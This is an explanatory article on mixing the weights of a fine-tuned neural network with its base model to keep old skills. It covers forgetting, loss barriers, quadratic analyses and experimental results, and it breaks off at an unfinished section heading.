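# Mixing the weights of a fine-tuned network with those of the original to get one model for both tasks

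## What is mixed, and what counts as success

Weight mixing is a method for keeping a neural network's old skills after it has learned a new one. A copy of a network that does one task well is trained on a second task, and then the weights of the copy and the original are averaged to make a single network of the same size. In favourable cases, this network does the new task nearly as well as the copy and the old task nearly as well as the original, but in unfavourable cases it falls short on both.

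### Networks, training and forgetting

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output, such as a score for each of a thousand labels. The output also depends on a long list of numbers called weights. The network is made of small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum (for instance, one that turns negative numbers into zero), and passes the result to the next layer. Even a small network has many weights. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Incremental Moment Matching*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017) give the example of a network with three inner layers of 800 units, enough to read handwritten digits, that has 1,917,610 weights.

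Training sets the weights, which start out random. A program compares the network's outputs with the right answers, and a formula called the loss turns the errors into one number, where lower is better. The program then works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves them all a small step that way, and repeats with more examples. People usually care about accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but training uses the loss because it changes smoothly with the weights, while accuracy changes in jumps.

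According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first train a "base model" for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, then refine it for particular uses. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. When discussing mixing, it is convenient to use "base model" more broadly, for the network just before the fine-tuning in question, even if it had already been refined. Its weights are θ0, and those of the fine-tuned model are θ1. The old task is what the base model already does well, and the new task is what fine-tuning should add.

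The loss in ordinary fine-tuning measures errors on the new task only. It doesn't protect the weights that the old task depends on, so performance on the old task often drops, sometimes to almost nothing. This drop is called forgetting, or "catastrophic forgetting" in much of the literature. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measures it as the increase in old-task loss over the whole of fine-tuning, L_old(θ1) − L_old(θ0). It can also be measured in points of accuracy lost on the old task.

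For a general-purpose model, the "old task" is many skills, and an average score across them can hide a loss in one of them. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, trained Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, on one new domain at a time. Its score on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, fell by as much as 67% relative to the base model. Reasoning scores rose in the same runs, so the average over all the tests stayed flat.

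### The mixing formula

Weight mixing combines the two lists of weights as follows:

θ(α) = (1−α)·θ0 + α·θ1

The mixing coefficient α is the share of the fine-tuned weights, from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). The formula applies to each weight separately. For example, a weight of 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the fine-tuned model becomes 0.225 at α = 0.25. As α grows, θ(α) moves along a straight line from the base model to the fine-tuned one, in a space with one axis for each weight. Every weight in one model must have a corresponding weight in the other, and an extra output layer added for the new task has none in the base model.

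Averaging the weights needs no training and leaves one model to store, which takes one forward pass (one run of the network) for each input. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with the older practice of ensembling, which takes two forward passes because it runs both networks on every input and averages their outputs. If fine-tuning has changed only the last layer, the two procedures give the same result, because the output is a linear function of the last layer's weights.

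In every other case they differ, since the weights of one layer multiply the results of another. For example, a toy network with two weights, a and b, and output a·b·x computes 4x both when a = 1 and b = 4 and when a = 4 and b = 1. Averaging the outputs of these two networks gives 4x again, but averaging their weights gives a = b = 2.5 and an output of 6.25x.

### The loss landscape

In a loss landscape, each possible list of weights is a place on a map, and the loss there is the height of the ground. Training moves the weights downhill. Each task has its own landscape over the same map, so the same weights can be in a valley for the new task and high on a slope for the old one.

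In an example model with a single weight w, the old-task loss is w², which is lowest at the base model, w = 0, and the new-task loss is 4(w−1)², which is lowest at the fine-tuned model, w = 1. The curvature (second derivative) is 2 for the old task and 8 for the new one, so moving w a given distance from a task's best value raises the loss four times as much on the new task. Halfway between the two models, the old-task loss is 0.25 and the new-task loss is 1, both lower than the averages of the endpoint losses, which are 0.5 and 2.

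Any bowl behaves like this. Mathematicians call a loss convex when, whichever two places on the map one picks, the ground between them never rises above a straight line stretched from one to the other:

L(θ(α)) ≤ (1−α)·L(θ0) + α·L(θ1)

If the losses on both tasks were convex functions of the weights, neither could rise above the straight line between its two endpoint values, for any two networks and any α. With many weights, a matrix called the Hessian describes the loss's curvature in every direction at a given point. A smooth loss is convex exactly when it doesn't curve downward in any direction at any point. Convexity of the loss wouldn't guarantee the same for accuracy. The straight line is also only an upper bound, so a convex loss could follow it exactly.

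Real networks lack even this. The toy network shows why. If the right output is 4x and the loss at x = 1 is (ab−4)², the loss is zero for both versions of the network and about 5.06 for their average. Lee and colleagues point out that the same thing happens in large networks, where shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Crisostomi (2026) counts the possible orderings in *Model Merging*. A layer of 800 units has 800! of them, and the digit network above has (800!)³.

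This rules out convexity. If the loss were convex, the average of all those equally good copies would be at least as good as each of them. But in that average all the units in a layer have the same weights, so the whole layer can do no more than a single unit could, and the network will barely be able to recognize digits.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights, varying only chance factors such as the order of the examples. When they mixed the weights of each pair, the error rose to the level of random guessing in every network they tried except the smallest. Mixing is much more likely to work with a fine-tuned model and its original, because fine-tuning starts from trained weights, but the general mathematics of networks doesn't guarantee it.

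### What a mix has to beat

A mixed model is not guaranteed to do well on both tasks, so its accuracy on each has to be measured. A natural way to show the results is to plot both accuracies against α. The old-task curve usually starts high and ends lower, and the new-task curve does the reverse.

Wortsman and colleagues compare the points on these curves with a baseline that chooses between the two models at random for each input, using the fine-tuned model with probability α and the base model otherwise. On both tasks, the baseline's expected accuracy lies exactly on the straight line between the two models' accuracies. If a mixed model only matches this line, its only advantage over the baseline is that it doesn't require storing a second model.

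An invented example makes the comparison concrete. The mix and the random choice both have α = 0.5.

| Invented example | Old task (%) | New task (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned model | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Random choice between them | 70 | 65 | 67.5 |
| A useful mix | 79 | 85 | 82 |

The mix loses one point on the old task and five on the new one, and it beats the random choice by 9 and 20 points. But the random choice is a weak baseline, because its mean score here is lower than that of the fine-tuned model alone. A mix at 72/70 would beat it on both tasks and still be a worse choice than the fine-tuned model for someone who values the two tasks equally.

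*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter measure, the average accuracy lost by using one model instead of two specialists. It is the best accuracy on each task anywhere on the path, averaged over the two tasks, minus the best average that any single mix reaches. If the endpoints and the mix in the table are the best points on their path, the loss is 85 − 82 = 3 points.

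How much accuracy a model may lose on the old task depends on its use, and neither measure determines that limit. Ilharco and colleagues aim to improve the new task without degrading the old one, and in practice they kept the loss of accuracy on the old task under one percentage point. A mix at 75/89 would fail by that standard, although its mean equals that of the mix in the table.

### Bumps and compromises

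The loss barrier puts a number on how badly a path misbehaves. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, give the definition, which they credit to Entezari and colleagues. In the notation used for mixing it reads:

B = max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [(1−α)·L(θ0) + α·L(θ1)] }

The loss barrier between two networks is the greatest height of the loss along the path between them above the straight line joining their endpoint losses. It is zero whenever the loss is convex. If it is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected. Since each task has its own loss, a base model and a fine-tuned model have one barrier for the old task and another for the new.

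Frankle and colleagues, who introduced the term, defined the barrier as the highest error on the path minus the mean error of the two endpoints, and counted anything under 2% as no barrier. Using the mean made no difference for them because their two networks had trained on the same task and were about equally good. But a base model and a fine-tuned model differ in how well they do the old task. If the old-task loss climbs evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, their formula gives a barrier of 0.5 even though the path has no bump and the rise is only forgetting, so the version that measures from the sloping line is the right one for mixing.

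A barrier can also show up clearly in the loss but barely in the accuracy. Ito and colleagues averaged very wide, independently trained networks and found accuracy close to that of the originals but clearly higher loss. The averaged networks mostly predicted the right label but with the wrong degree of confidence. Rescaling the outputs, which doesn't change the predicted labels, brought the loss barrier close to zero.

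The barrier describes the worst point on the path, but a user wants the best one. A low barrier therefore doesn't prove that mixing works, though people often treat it as proof. In the invented example, if both accuracies followed their straight lines exactly, there would be no barrier, yet the halfway mix would score 70/65, no better on average than choosing one of the two networks at random for each input.

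Such poor compromises occur in practice. *On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning* (2026) describes mixes of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, before and after fine-tuning on satellite images. The old task was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. More fine-tuned weight improved accuracy on the satellite images, but ImageNet accuracy fell past the 1% tolerance even when the share of fine-tuned weights was low. After enough fine-tuning, however, a light mix improved both tasks. In one comparison by Kumar and colleagues, their own training method reached at least 80% on a new navigation task while keeping at least 70% on CountBenchQA, which none of the mixes they tried did. Both results can occur without a bump if old accuracy falls steadily as new accuracy rises.

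The same path can have a dip in accuracy and a point better than its nearest endpoint. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) mixed the weights of pairs of independently trained image classifiers in different proportions, after reordering the units of one to match the other. Accuracy fell towards the middle of the path. With roughly a tenth of the other network mixed in, though, it was higher than at the nearest endpoint, by about 0.18 percentage points on average in the widest networks of their main comparison. The gain is tiny and both networks had learned the same task, so the result is weak evidence about forgetting.

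### Two meanings of "both tasks"

In some work the two tasks share their labels and differ only in the data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs and then tested whether it could still recognise the same kinds of object in sketches, sculptures and unusual scenes. Fine-tuning tends to damage robustness here, but much of what the model learns about lemons from photographs should also help it recognise drawings of them. The mixed model can therefore beat both the original and the fine-tuned model on the same test, and in their experiments it did.

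In other work, the old and new tasks are different in kind. Ilharco and colleagues kept ImageNet as the old task and fine-tuned on tasks such as recognizing traffic signs and house numbers. Learning to read house numbers has no obvious bearing on telling dog breeds apart, so usually the best one can hope for is that performance on the old task doesn't get worse. This category includes forgetting in the everyday sense and most uses of mixing on language models, where the old task is a broad set of general skills. Good results on different kinds of images of the same objects, such as sketches of lemons, are weak evidence that a mix will keep an unrelated skill.

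### Dates

In 2014 Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe found no significant obstacles on the straight path from a network's random starting weights to its trained ones (*Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*). In 2020 *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* reported different behaviour in modern networks. Incremental Moment Matching (IMM), which merges networks trained on successive tasks, dates from 2017. Wortsman and colleagues introduced WiSE-FT in 2021, and Ilharco and colleagues introduced PAINT in 2022. Work on language models came later. In 2026 Crisostomi cited models fine-tuned for animal sounds and for robotics that had regained their ability to follow instructions when their weights were mixed with the base model's.

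## Why a point between the two networks can do both tasks

The loss landscape is flat at the bottom of a valley, so a short step from there in any direction raises the loss very little. The base model is near such a point for the old task, and the fine-tuned model is near one for the new task. A short step from the fine-tuned model back towards the base model therefore barely raises the loss on the new task. The same step can greatly reduce the loss on the old task, because the fine-tuned model is high on a slope for that task.

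### Two parabolas

Suppose θ0 minimises the old-task loss, θ1 minimises the new-task loss, and each loss is quadratic in α on the line between them. Let A = L_old(θ1) − L_old(θ0) be the forgetting, and let B = L_new(θ0) − L_new(θ1) be the base model's shortfall on the new task.

A quadratic with its minimum at α = 0 has the form c + kα². At α = 0 the old-task loss is L_old(θ0), which gives c, and at α = 1 it is higher by A, so k = A. The same argument from the other end gives the new-task loss:

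L_old(θ(α)) = L_old(θ0) + α²A

L_new(θ(α)) = L_new(θ1) + (1−α)²B

The total increase in loss from using one network for both tasks is α²A + (1−α)²B. Its derivative, 2αA − 2(1−α)B, is zero at α = B/(A+B), where the total equals AB/(A+B).

If A = B = 1, either network alone has a total excess loss of 1. The midpoint has an excess loss of 0.25 on each task, for a total of 0.5. The total is lower because each task's excess loss grows with the square of the distance from the network that does that task best. At α = 0.9, for example, the mix has undone 19% of the forgetting, since 0.9² = 0.81, and has given up only 1% of what fine-tuning gained on the new task. Choosing between the two networks at random has an expected excess loss of αA + (1−α)B, and the mix's excess loss is always lower by α(1−α)(A+B).

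Mixing helps less when A and B are unequal. In the single-weight example, where the losses were w² and 4(w−1)², A = 1 and B = 4.

| A | B | Best α | Old-task cost | New-task cost | Total at best α | Total at midpoint | Total at better endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
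| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1 |

The best mix lowers the total loss by at most half compared with the better endpoint, and by less the more A and B differ. The midpoint beats both endpoints only if the larger of A and B is less than three times the smaller. The total weights loss on the two tasks equally, so someone who cares twice as much about the old task should double A before choosing α.

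In a network with many weights, the forgetting A is ½δᵀHδ, where δ = θ1 − θ0 is the change from fine-tuning and H is the Hessian of the old-task loss. This is half the squared distance moved times the curvature in that direction. B has the same form but uses the new task's Hessian. These formulas describe only the line between the two networks. The best joint point usually lies off that line, which is why IMM uses Fisher-weighted averaging.

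### When the assumptions fail

Training usually stops before a network reaches an exact minimum, and the data used to test the old task may differ from the data used to train the base model. The old-task loss can therefore have a slope at α = 0. If it slopes upward and half of A comes from the slope, the loss rises by 0.5αA + 0.5α²A. At α = 0.1, that is 0.055A instead of 0.01A, so a light mix no longer leaves the old task nearly unchanged. If the loss slopes downward, a light mix improves both tasks, as happened with the satellite images.

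The fine-tuned model may also miss the minimum of the new-task loss on unseen data, because fine-tuning lowers the loss on its training examples. A model that has overfitted its training set has gone past the best point for unseen data, and moving back toward the original weights improves performance on the new task too. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a possible example, with a model fine-tuned on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. Mixing at α = 0.5 raised its accuracy on a held-out set of birds from 71.6% to 82.3%, and its accuracy on CUB-200 from 91.1% to 91.5%. This was a single run on one network, and the 0.4-point gain could be chance. If fine-tuning stops too early, the minimum lies beyond α = 1, and moving back raises the new-task loss in proportion to the size of the step.

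The quadratic shape matters most. Suppose the old-task cost is sin²(πα/2) and the new-task cost is cos²(πα/2). Each network is at a minimum of its own task's cost, which has zero slope there, and A = B = 1, as in the first row of the table. But the two costs add up to 1 at every α, so no mixture has a lower total cost than either network alone. Unlike a quadratic, each cost rises steeply in the middle of the path and levels off towards the far end.

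A weaker guarantee survives without the quadratic assumption. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a standard inequality for L-smooth functions, whose gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. If the old-task loss has zero gradient at the base model, the inequality becomes

L_old(θ(α)) − L_old(θ0) ≤ (L/2)·α²·‖θ1 − θ0‖²

The upper bound on the increase in old-task loss therefore falls in proportion to α², whatever the shape of the loss. But L must be at least as large as the greatest curvature in any direction, so the bound can be far above A. In that case, it doesn't rule out that a mix at α = 0.5 forgets as much as the fine-tuned model.

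### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

No approximation is necessary if fine-tuning changes only the last layer and that layer is linear. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features g(x), which is the same in both models, and the last layer multiplies the features by its weights W. The mixed network computes

g(x)ᵀ[(1−α)W0 + αW1] = (1−α)·g(x)ᵀW0 + α·g(x)ᵀW1

The right-hand side is the average of the two models' outputs. For example, with features (2, 1), weights of (1, 0) give an output of 2 and weights of (0.5, 3) give 4. The average weights, (0.75, 1.5), give 3, which is the average of the two outputs. The equality holds for the raw scores, before the network converts them to probabilities.

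When only the last layer is fine-tuned, there can't be a loss barrier between the two networks on either task, because the scores are linear in the weights and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is a convex function of the scores. In their experiments with this kind of fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues traced the gains of WiSE-FT to the two models' complementary predictions.

When fine-tuning changes every layer, averaging the weights only approximates averaging the outputs. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) worked out how much the two differ. The difference matters in practice because averaging the outputs of several networks often gives fewer errors than the best of them, so a weight average that behaves like an output average should also give fewer errors, while needing only as much compute to run as one network.

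The average of the two networks' outputs minus the output of the weight-averaged network exactly equals a weighted integral of the outputs' second derivative along the line between the networks. The weighting integrates to α(1−α)/2. This gap depends only on how the outputs curve along that line, so it is zero when they are linear in the weights, as they are in the last layer's weights. In the toy network with output a·b·x, the second derivative between (1, 4) and (4, 1) is −18x everywhere. At α = 0.5 the weighting integrates to 1/8, so the gap is −2.25x, which is the average output, 4x, minus the output of the averaged weights, 6.25x.

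From this they derive an approximation for the difference in loss:

L_weights − L_outputs ≈ [α(1−α)/2] · { −d²L_weights/dα² + β²·E[Var(Δf)] }

L_weights is the loss of the weight-averaged network, and L_outputs is the loss of the output average. A negative result favours averaging the weights. The factor in front is zero at both ends and reaches its maximum of 1/8 halfway between them.

The term −d²L_weights/dα² is minus the curvature of the loss along the line. If the loss is convex there, this term is negative and favours the weight average.

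The other term is never negative, so it favours averaging the outputs. Δf is the list of differences between the two models' scores for an input, one for each label. Var is the variance of those differences when a label is drawn at random with the probabilities that the weight-averaged network assigns, and E averages over inputs. β rescales the scores so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy. The term is small when the two models give similar scores or when the weight-averaged network is confident. For example, if two labels have score differences of +2 and −2, β = 1, and the weight-averaged network gives each label a probability of 50%, the variance is 4 and the term adds 0.5 to the loss difference at α = 0.5. If the probabilities are 99% and 1% instead, it adds only about 0.02.

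The curvature and variance terms are related. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss curves upward along the line between the two networks even if the scores change linearly. In that case the two terms cancel, and averaging the weights performs as well as averaging the outputs. Weight averaging does better only when the curvature is larger than the variance term, which a convex loss alone does not guarantee.

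The derivation assumes that the scores are roughly quadratic along the line and not too far from linear. Wortsman and colleagues tested the resulting approximation on 21 pairs of CLIP models at eleven values of α, using ImageNet and five shifted versions of it. Six of the pairs were a fine-tuned model and the network it started from. When they excluded models trained at the highest learning rate (the size of each training step), the approximation correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and error and usually had the right sign. They didn't expect it to be accurate at the highest rate, because those models had moved far from their starting weights. The tests cover one set of labels, so they are better evidence for the comparison between the two kinds of averaging than for any claim about unrelated old skills.

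### Curvature in real language models

The formula A = ½δᵀHδ can be tested because it predicts forgetting from the curvature at the base model. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pretrained language models with 60 million weights on general web text, then fine-tuned them on computer code, using the loss on web text as the old-task loss.

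They expanded this loss to second order around the base model and dropped the gradient term, because long pretraining should make the gradient small. For each fine-tuning run, they computed ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the actual change in weights and H is the Hessian at the base model, and added it to the base model's loss. They then compared this prediction with the observed loss after fine-tuning.

The prediction was usually too high. It was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small and became less accurate as the rate grew. A higher rate can move the weights farther from the base model, and the prediction uses only the curvature at that starting point. Farther away, the terms the expansion omits can dominate, and here they mostly kept the loss below the parabola. The prediction was also less accurate for models with more pretraining.

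Suppose the curvature at the base model gives only an upper bound on forgetting, predicting that the old-task loss will rise by Q when the observed rise is a smaller amount, A. Near the base model, mixing raises that loss by about α²Q, so the rule α²A underestimates the rise. In the sine example, where mixing gains nothing, the curvature predicts a rise of about 2.47 and the true rise is 1. The experiments compared losses only at the fine-tuned models and did not measure the old-task loss at points in between or the curvature of the new task. They support the quadratic approximation for gentle fine-tuning but leave open whether it holds for aggressive fine-tuning.

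Watts and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce forgetting by pretraining models in flatter regions of the loss landscape. One method was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each training step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation. They compared models that had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. When a 60-million-weight model was fine-tuned on code, its loss on web text rose by 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 if it had been pretrained with the standard optimizer. Curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was lower with SAM, and they attribute the improvement to this rather than to smaller changes in the weights.

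A larger experiment used SAM only in a late phase of training OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model's average benchmark score was slightly lower than its counterpart's, at 42.9 against 43.2. It then lost 31% less than the counterpart when fine-tuned on one mathematics dataset (MetaMath), 22% less on another (StackMathQA) and 35% less on an instruction-following dataset (Tülu-3). The paper's results section also counts the fourth dataset, on music, as an improvement, but its conclusion reports no reduction in forgetting there.

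The study didn't mix any weights, but the parabolas suggest that mixing would work better with a flatter base model. If B is 0.5 and A falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the best α rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, and the total loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.08.

### What theory can prove

*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about mixing base and fine-tuned weights in linear regression with many more weights than training examples. The base model's weights are those with the smallest norm that fit the old task's data exactly. Fine-tuning moves them to the nearest weights that fit the new data exactly, or part of the way there if a penalty discourages large moves.

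In this setting the old-task error of the mix is approximately α² times that of the fine-tuned model, the same law as α²A. The new-task error has an extra ingredient, because the new data contain noise and fine-tuning fits some of it. When fine-tuning fits the data exactly, their formulas reduce to a constant plus

(1−α)²D + α²V

where D is the error that the new data can correct and V is the error from fitting noise. The minimum is at α = D/(D+V), which is below 1 whenever there is noise. With D = 1 and V = 0.25, the best α is 0.8 and the error above the constant is 0.2, against 0.25 for the fine-tuned model. Mixing can therefore help even someone who has no interest in the old task.

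The theorem holds with high probability when the penalty is suitably small. The mix has a lower new-task error than the fine-tuned model for every α between a threshold and 1. The sum of its errors on the two tasks is lower than the fine-tuned model's for every α between half that threshold and 1.

The proof makes demanding assumptions. The two tasks must share most of their true weights, the new task's inputs must vary in far fewer directions than the old task's, and the noise must not be negligible. The base model must also perform well on the old task even though it has fitted that task's noise. More importantly, the model is linear, so averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs. Hao and colleagues connect the proof to real networks by assuming that fine-tuning stays close enough to the base model for the outputs to be approximately linear in the change of weights. The proof therefore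 explains why averaging helps when a network behaves linearly, but doesn't establish whether a given network does.

Their experiments agree with the prediction about noise. They fine-tuned three language models to follow instructions, with a penalty on large weights, and then mixed each one with its base model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, the score rose slightly for all three models, from 5.84 to 5.96 for Llama-3-8B, from 6.81 to 7.10 for Qwen2-7B and from 6.59 to 6.83 for Gemma-2-9B.

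In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) bound how much is lost by using only mixes of two models, without assuming a linear model. They mixed two fine-tuned models that generate traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars, one trained mainly for dangerous scenarios and the other mainly for realistic ones. For any weighting of the two goals, the best mix falls short of the best possible network by at most a constant times the squared distance between the two models. The proof requires both reward functions to be smooth and strongly concave near the two models. Strongly concave means that they curve downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This is a strong assumption for a large network, whose Hessian typically has a few large curvatures and many small ones. The theorem also concerns two fine-tuned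 models with related goals, so it doesn't directly cover a base model and its fine-tuned copy.

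## Fine-tuning so that the path stays usable

Mixing works when the losses on both tasks behave simply along the line from the base model to the fine-tuned one. This depends partly on choices made before mixing, the first being which weights to fine-tune from.

### The starting point

Goodfellow and colleagues computed the loss along the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained ones. For fully connected networks that read handwritten digits (MNIST), the curve was almost convex, flat near the random weights and then falling smoothly. For a convolutional network for small photographs, the curve had a wide, shallow barrier of higher loss near the start. The line between two separately trained networks also crossed a barrier.

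A toy network of the form a·b·x was enough to reproduce these shapes. If the target output is 1 when x = 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². This loss falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the line from (a, b) = (0, 0) to (1, 1), but on the line between the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint.

Larger networks behave differently. In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle repeated the experiment with VGG-16 and ResNet-20, which classify small photographs, and ResNet-50, which classifies ImageNet pictures. The loss stayed near its starting value along most of the line. For ResNet-50, it did not drop at any of the 100 sampled points before the trained network.

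A random network has no skills to preserve, so lines that start from a partly trained network are more relevant to mixing. Frankle also drew lines from checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to the end of the same run. Barriers appeared on lines from very early checkpoints, starting at about step 16 of 62,560 in VGG-16 and ResNet-20 and step 256 of 112,590 in ResNet-50. Lines from checkpoints later in training had no barriers.

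In an earlier, different test, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network separately and checked for a barrier between them. Only their smallest network had no barrier when the copies were separate from the start, so they also tried copying the network after some training. The finished copies had no barrier between them with 2,000 steps of shared training for ResNet-20, 1,000 for VGG-16, 18 passes through the data for ResNet-50 and 28 for Inception-v3, another ImageNet network.

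The table compares the two tests on the three networks they share. It gives the share of training after which the barrier was gone.

| Network | Between two copies split at that point | Between that checkpoint and the end of its run |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | 13% |
| ResNet-20 | 3% | 3% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 44% |

The right-hand column is closer to weight mixing because the network at one end of the line was trained from the network at the other. For two of the three networks, that line takes longer to become usable. The comparison is rough because the test with copies ignores rises in error below 2 percentage points. Both tests suggest that mixing works better when the base model is well past the early part of its training, as nearly all base models are.

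Longer training after the split did not bring the barrier back. When Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for a full-length run after the split, the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the shorter runs. But the copies continued training on the same data, so this is weak evidence about long training on a new task.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, did change the task. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, and also to recognize 345 kinds of object in photographs, clip art or quick line drawings. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random weights on each dataset.

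Two networks fine-tuned separately on the same dataset generally had no barrier between them, and some of their mixes were slightly better than either network. Two networks trained from random weights had a clear barrier, even when both started from the same ones. The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together. On clip art, the distance between the weights was 178 for the fine-tuned pair and 822 for the pair trained from random weights. On chest X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, yet only the pair trained from random weights had a clear barrier, so distance alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

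Mixing the weights of networks fine-tuned on different kinds of pictures also worked well, with accuracy rising in the middle of the path. This is encouraging for mixing across tasks, although the pictures all shared the same 345 labels. Neyshabur and colleagues did not test the line from the base model to a fine-tuned one. Their fine-tuned networks had new, randomly initialized output layers that the ImageNet model lacked.

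### The "same basin" claim

Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned networks stay in the same basin of the loss landscape. They defined a basin as a convex set of weights within which the loss is nearly constant on average and beyond which it rises. They checked pairs of fine-tuned networks against this definition using the error on the new task, but didn't measure how the old-task loss varied between the networks. A base model that does the new task badly could hardly share such a basin for the new task with a model that does it well.

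Later papers state the result more strongly. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) cites it as showing empirically that fine-tuning from one set of pretrained weights "always leads to the same basin". *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, January 2026) presents as a theorem that two models fine-tuned from the same base model, possibly on different tasks or with different settings, remain in the base model's basin.

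Neyshabur and colleagues observed the pattern in one kind of network on four datasets, but they did not prove that it always holds. Their own experiments show that it doesn't hold for all settings, because fine-tuning on the chest X-rays at a learning rate of 0.1 failed to converge and so did not end in any basin.

Yang and colleagues then derive the absence of a barrier from the theorem. Their proof assumes that the basin is approximately convex locally, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also point out that the two language models they mix, one trained to answer directly and the other to reason at length, have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. That doesn't rule out a barrier, because two lists of weights with the same norm and a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that norm, and the loss can change a great deal over such a distance.

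For a pair of Qwen3-4B models, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 78.4% with none of the reasoning model in the mix, 81.0% with 30%, 85.3% with 50%, 89.9% with 70% and 88.2% with 100%. The path between these two models is therefore usable on these tests, but another pair, or another skill of the original model, needs its own measurement.

### Learning rate and duration

The learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far fine-tuning moves the weights. *On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning* describes a satellite-image experiment in which training was long and changed every weight. The researchers divided the training images among eight simulated clients, one for each country. Each client trained its own copy of CLIP, and a server averaged the copies after every round.

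Full fine-tuning raised the model's mean average precision on the satellite images from 26.2 to 78.3 but reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 75.6% to 7.8%. Even mixes with a small share of this model's weights broke the 1% limit on ImageNet, so the researchers also tried mixing checkpoints from shorter runs, which balanced the two tasks better.

Although shorter runs were better in some respects, only extended training reached the highest scores on the satellite images or produced the light mixes that improved both tasks. The researchers suggest that short runs don't adapt the model's internal features enough. It therefore makes sense to save several checkpoints during fine-tuning and test mixes of each with the base model. Stopping early is not a substitute for mixing, because training follows a curved path rather than the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights, where the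 mixes lie.

It is hard to attribute the poor trade-off to duration alone, because the researchers also averaged across clients with very different data and trained both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder. Ilharco and colleagues had trained only the image encoder for PAINT. With the text encoder frozen, the satellite model kept 63.1% accuracy on ImageNet before any mixing and still scored 74.8 on the new task.

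Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, did better still, with 75.1% on ImageNet and 79.1% on the satellite images. But its accuracy on RESISC45, another set of overhead images, fell from the base model's 69.2% to 40.4%, so a model can score well on ImageNet and still have lost other skills.

Research on a related problem, merging several models fine-tuned from the same base, gives more evidence against long training. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) describes image and language models fine-tuned for between 2 and 2,048 steps on each dataset. Training for too long lowered the merged model's accuracy by more than 2.4% with every merging method. Briefly trained models merged with task arithmetic, a simple method, even beat longer-trained models merged with TIES, a more elaborate one. However, when several fine-tuned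 models are merged, their changes can interfere with one another, which can't happen with a single fine-tuned model and its base.

A high learning rate can create a barrier. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) reports that merging fails when the learning rate is too large, or when weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, is too strong. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, known as warm-up, may help. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues used warm-up to reduce the barrier between two small digit-reading networks from about 2.9 percentage points to 0.2. Both networks started from the same random weights, so it is uncertain how much warm-up helps when fine-tuning a large pretrained model.

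### Penalties that pull towards the base model

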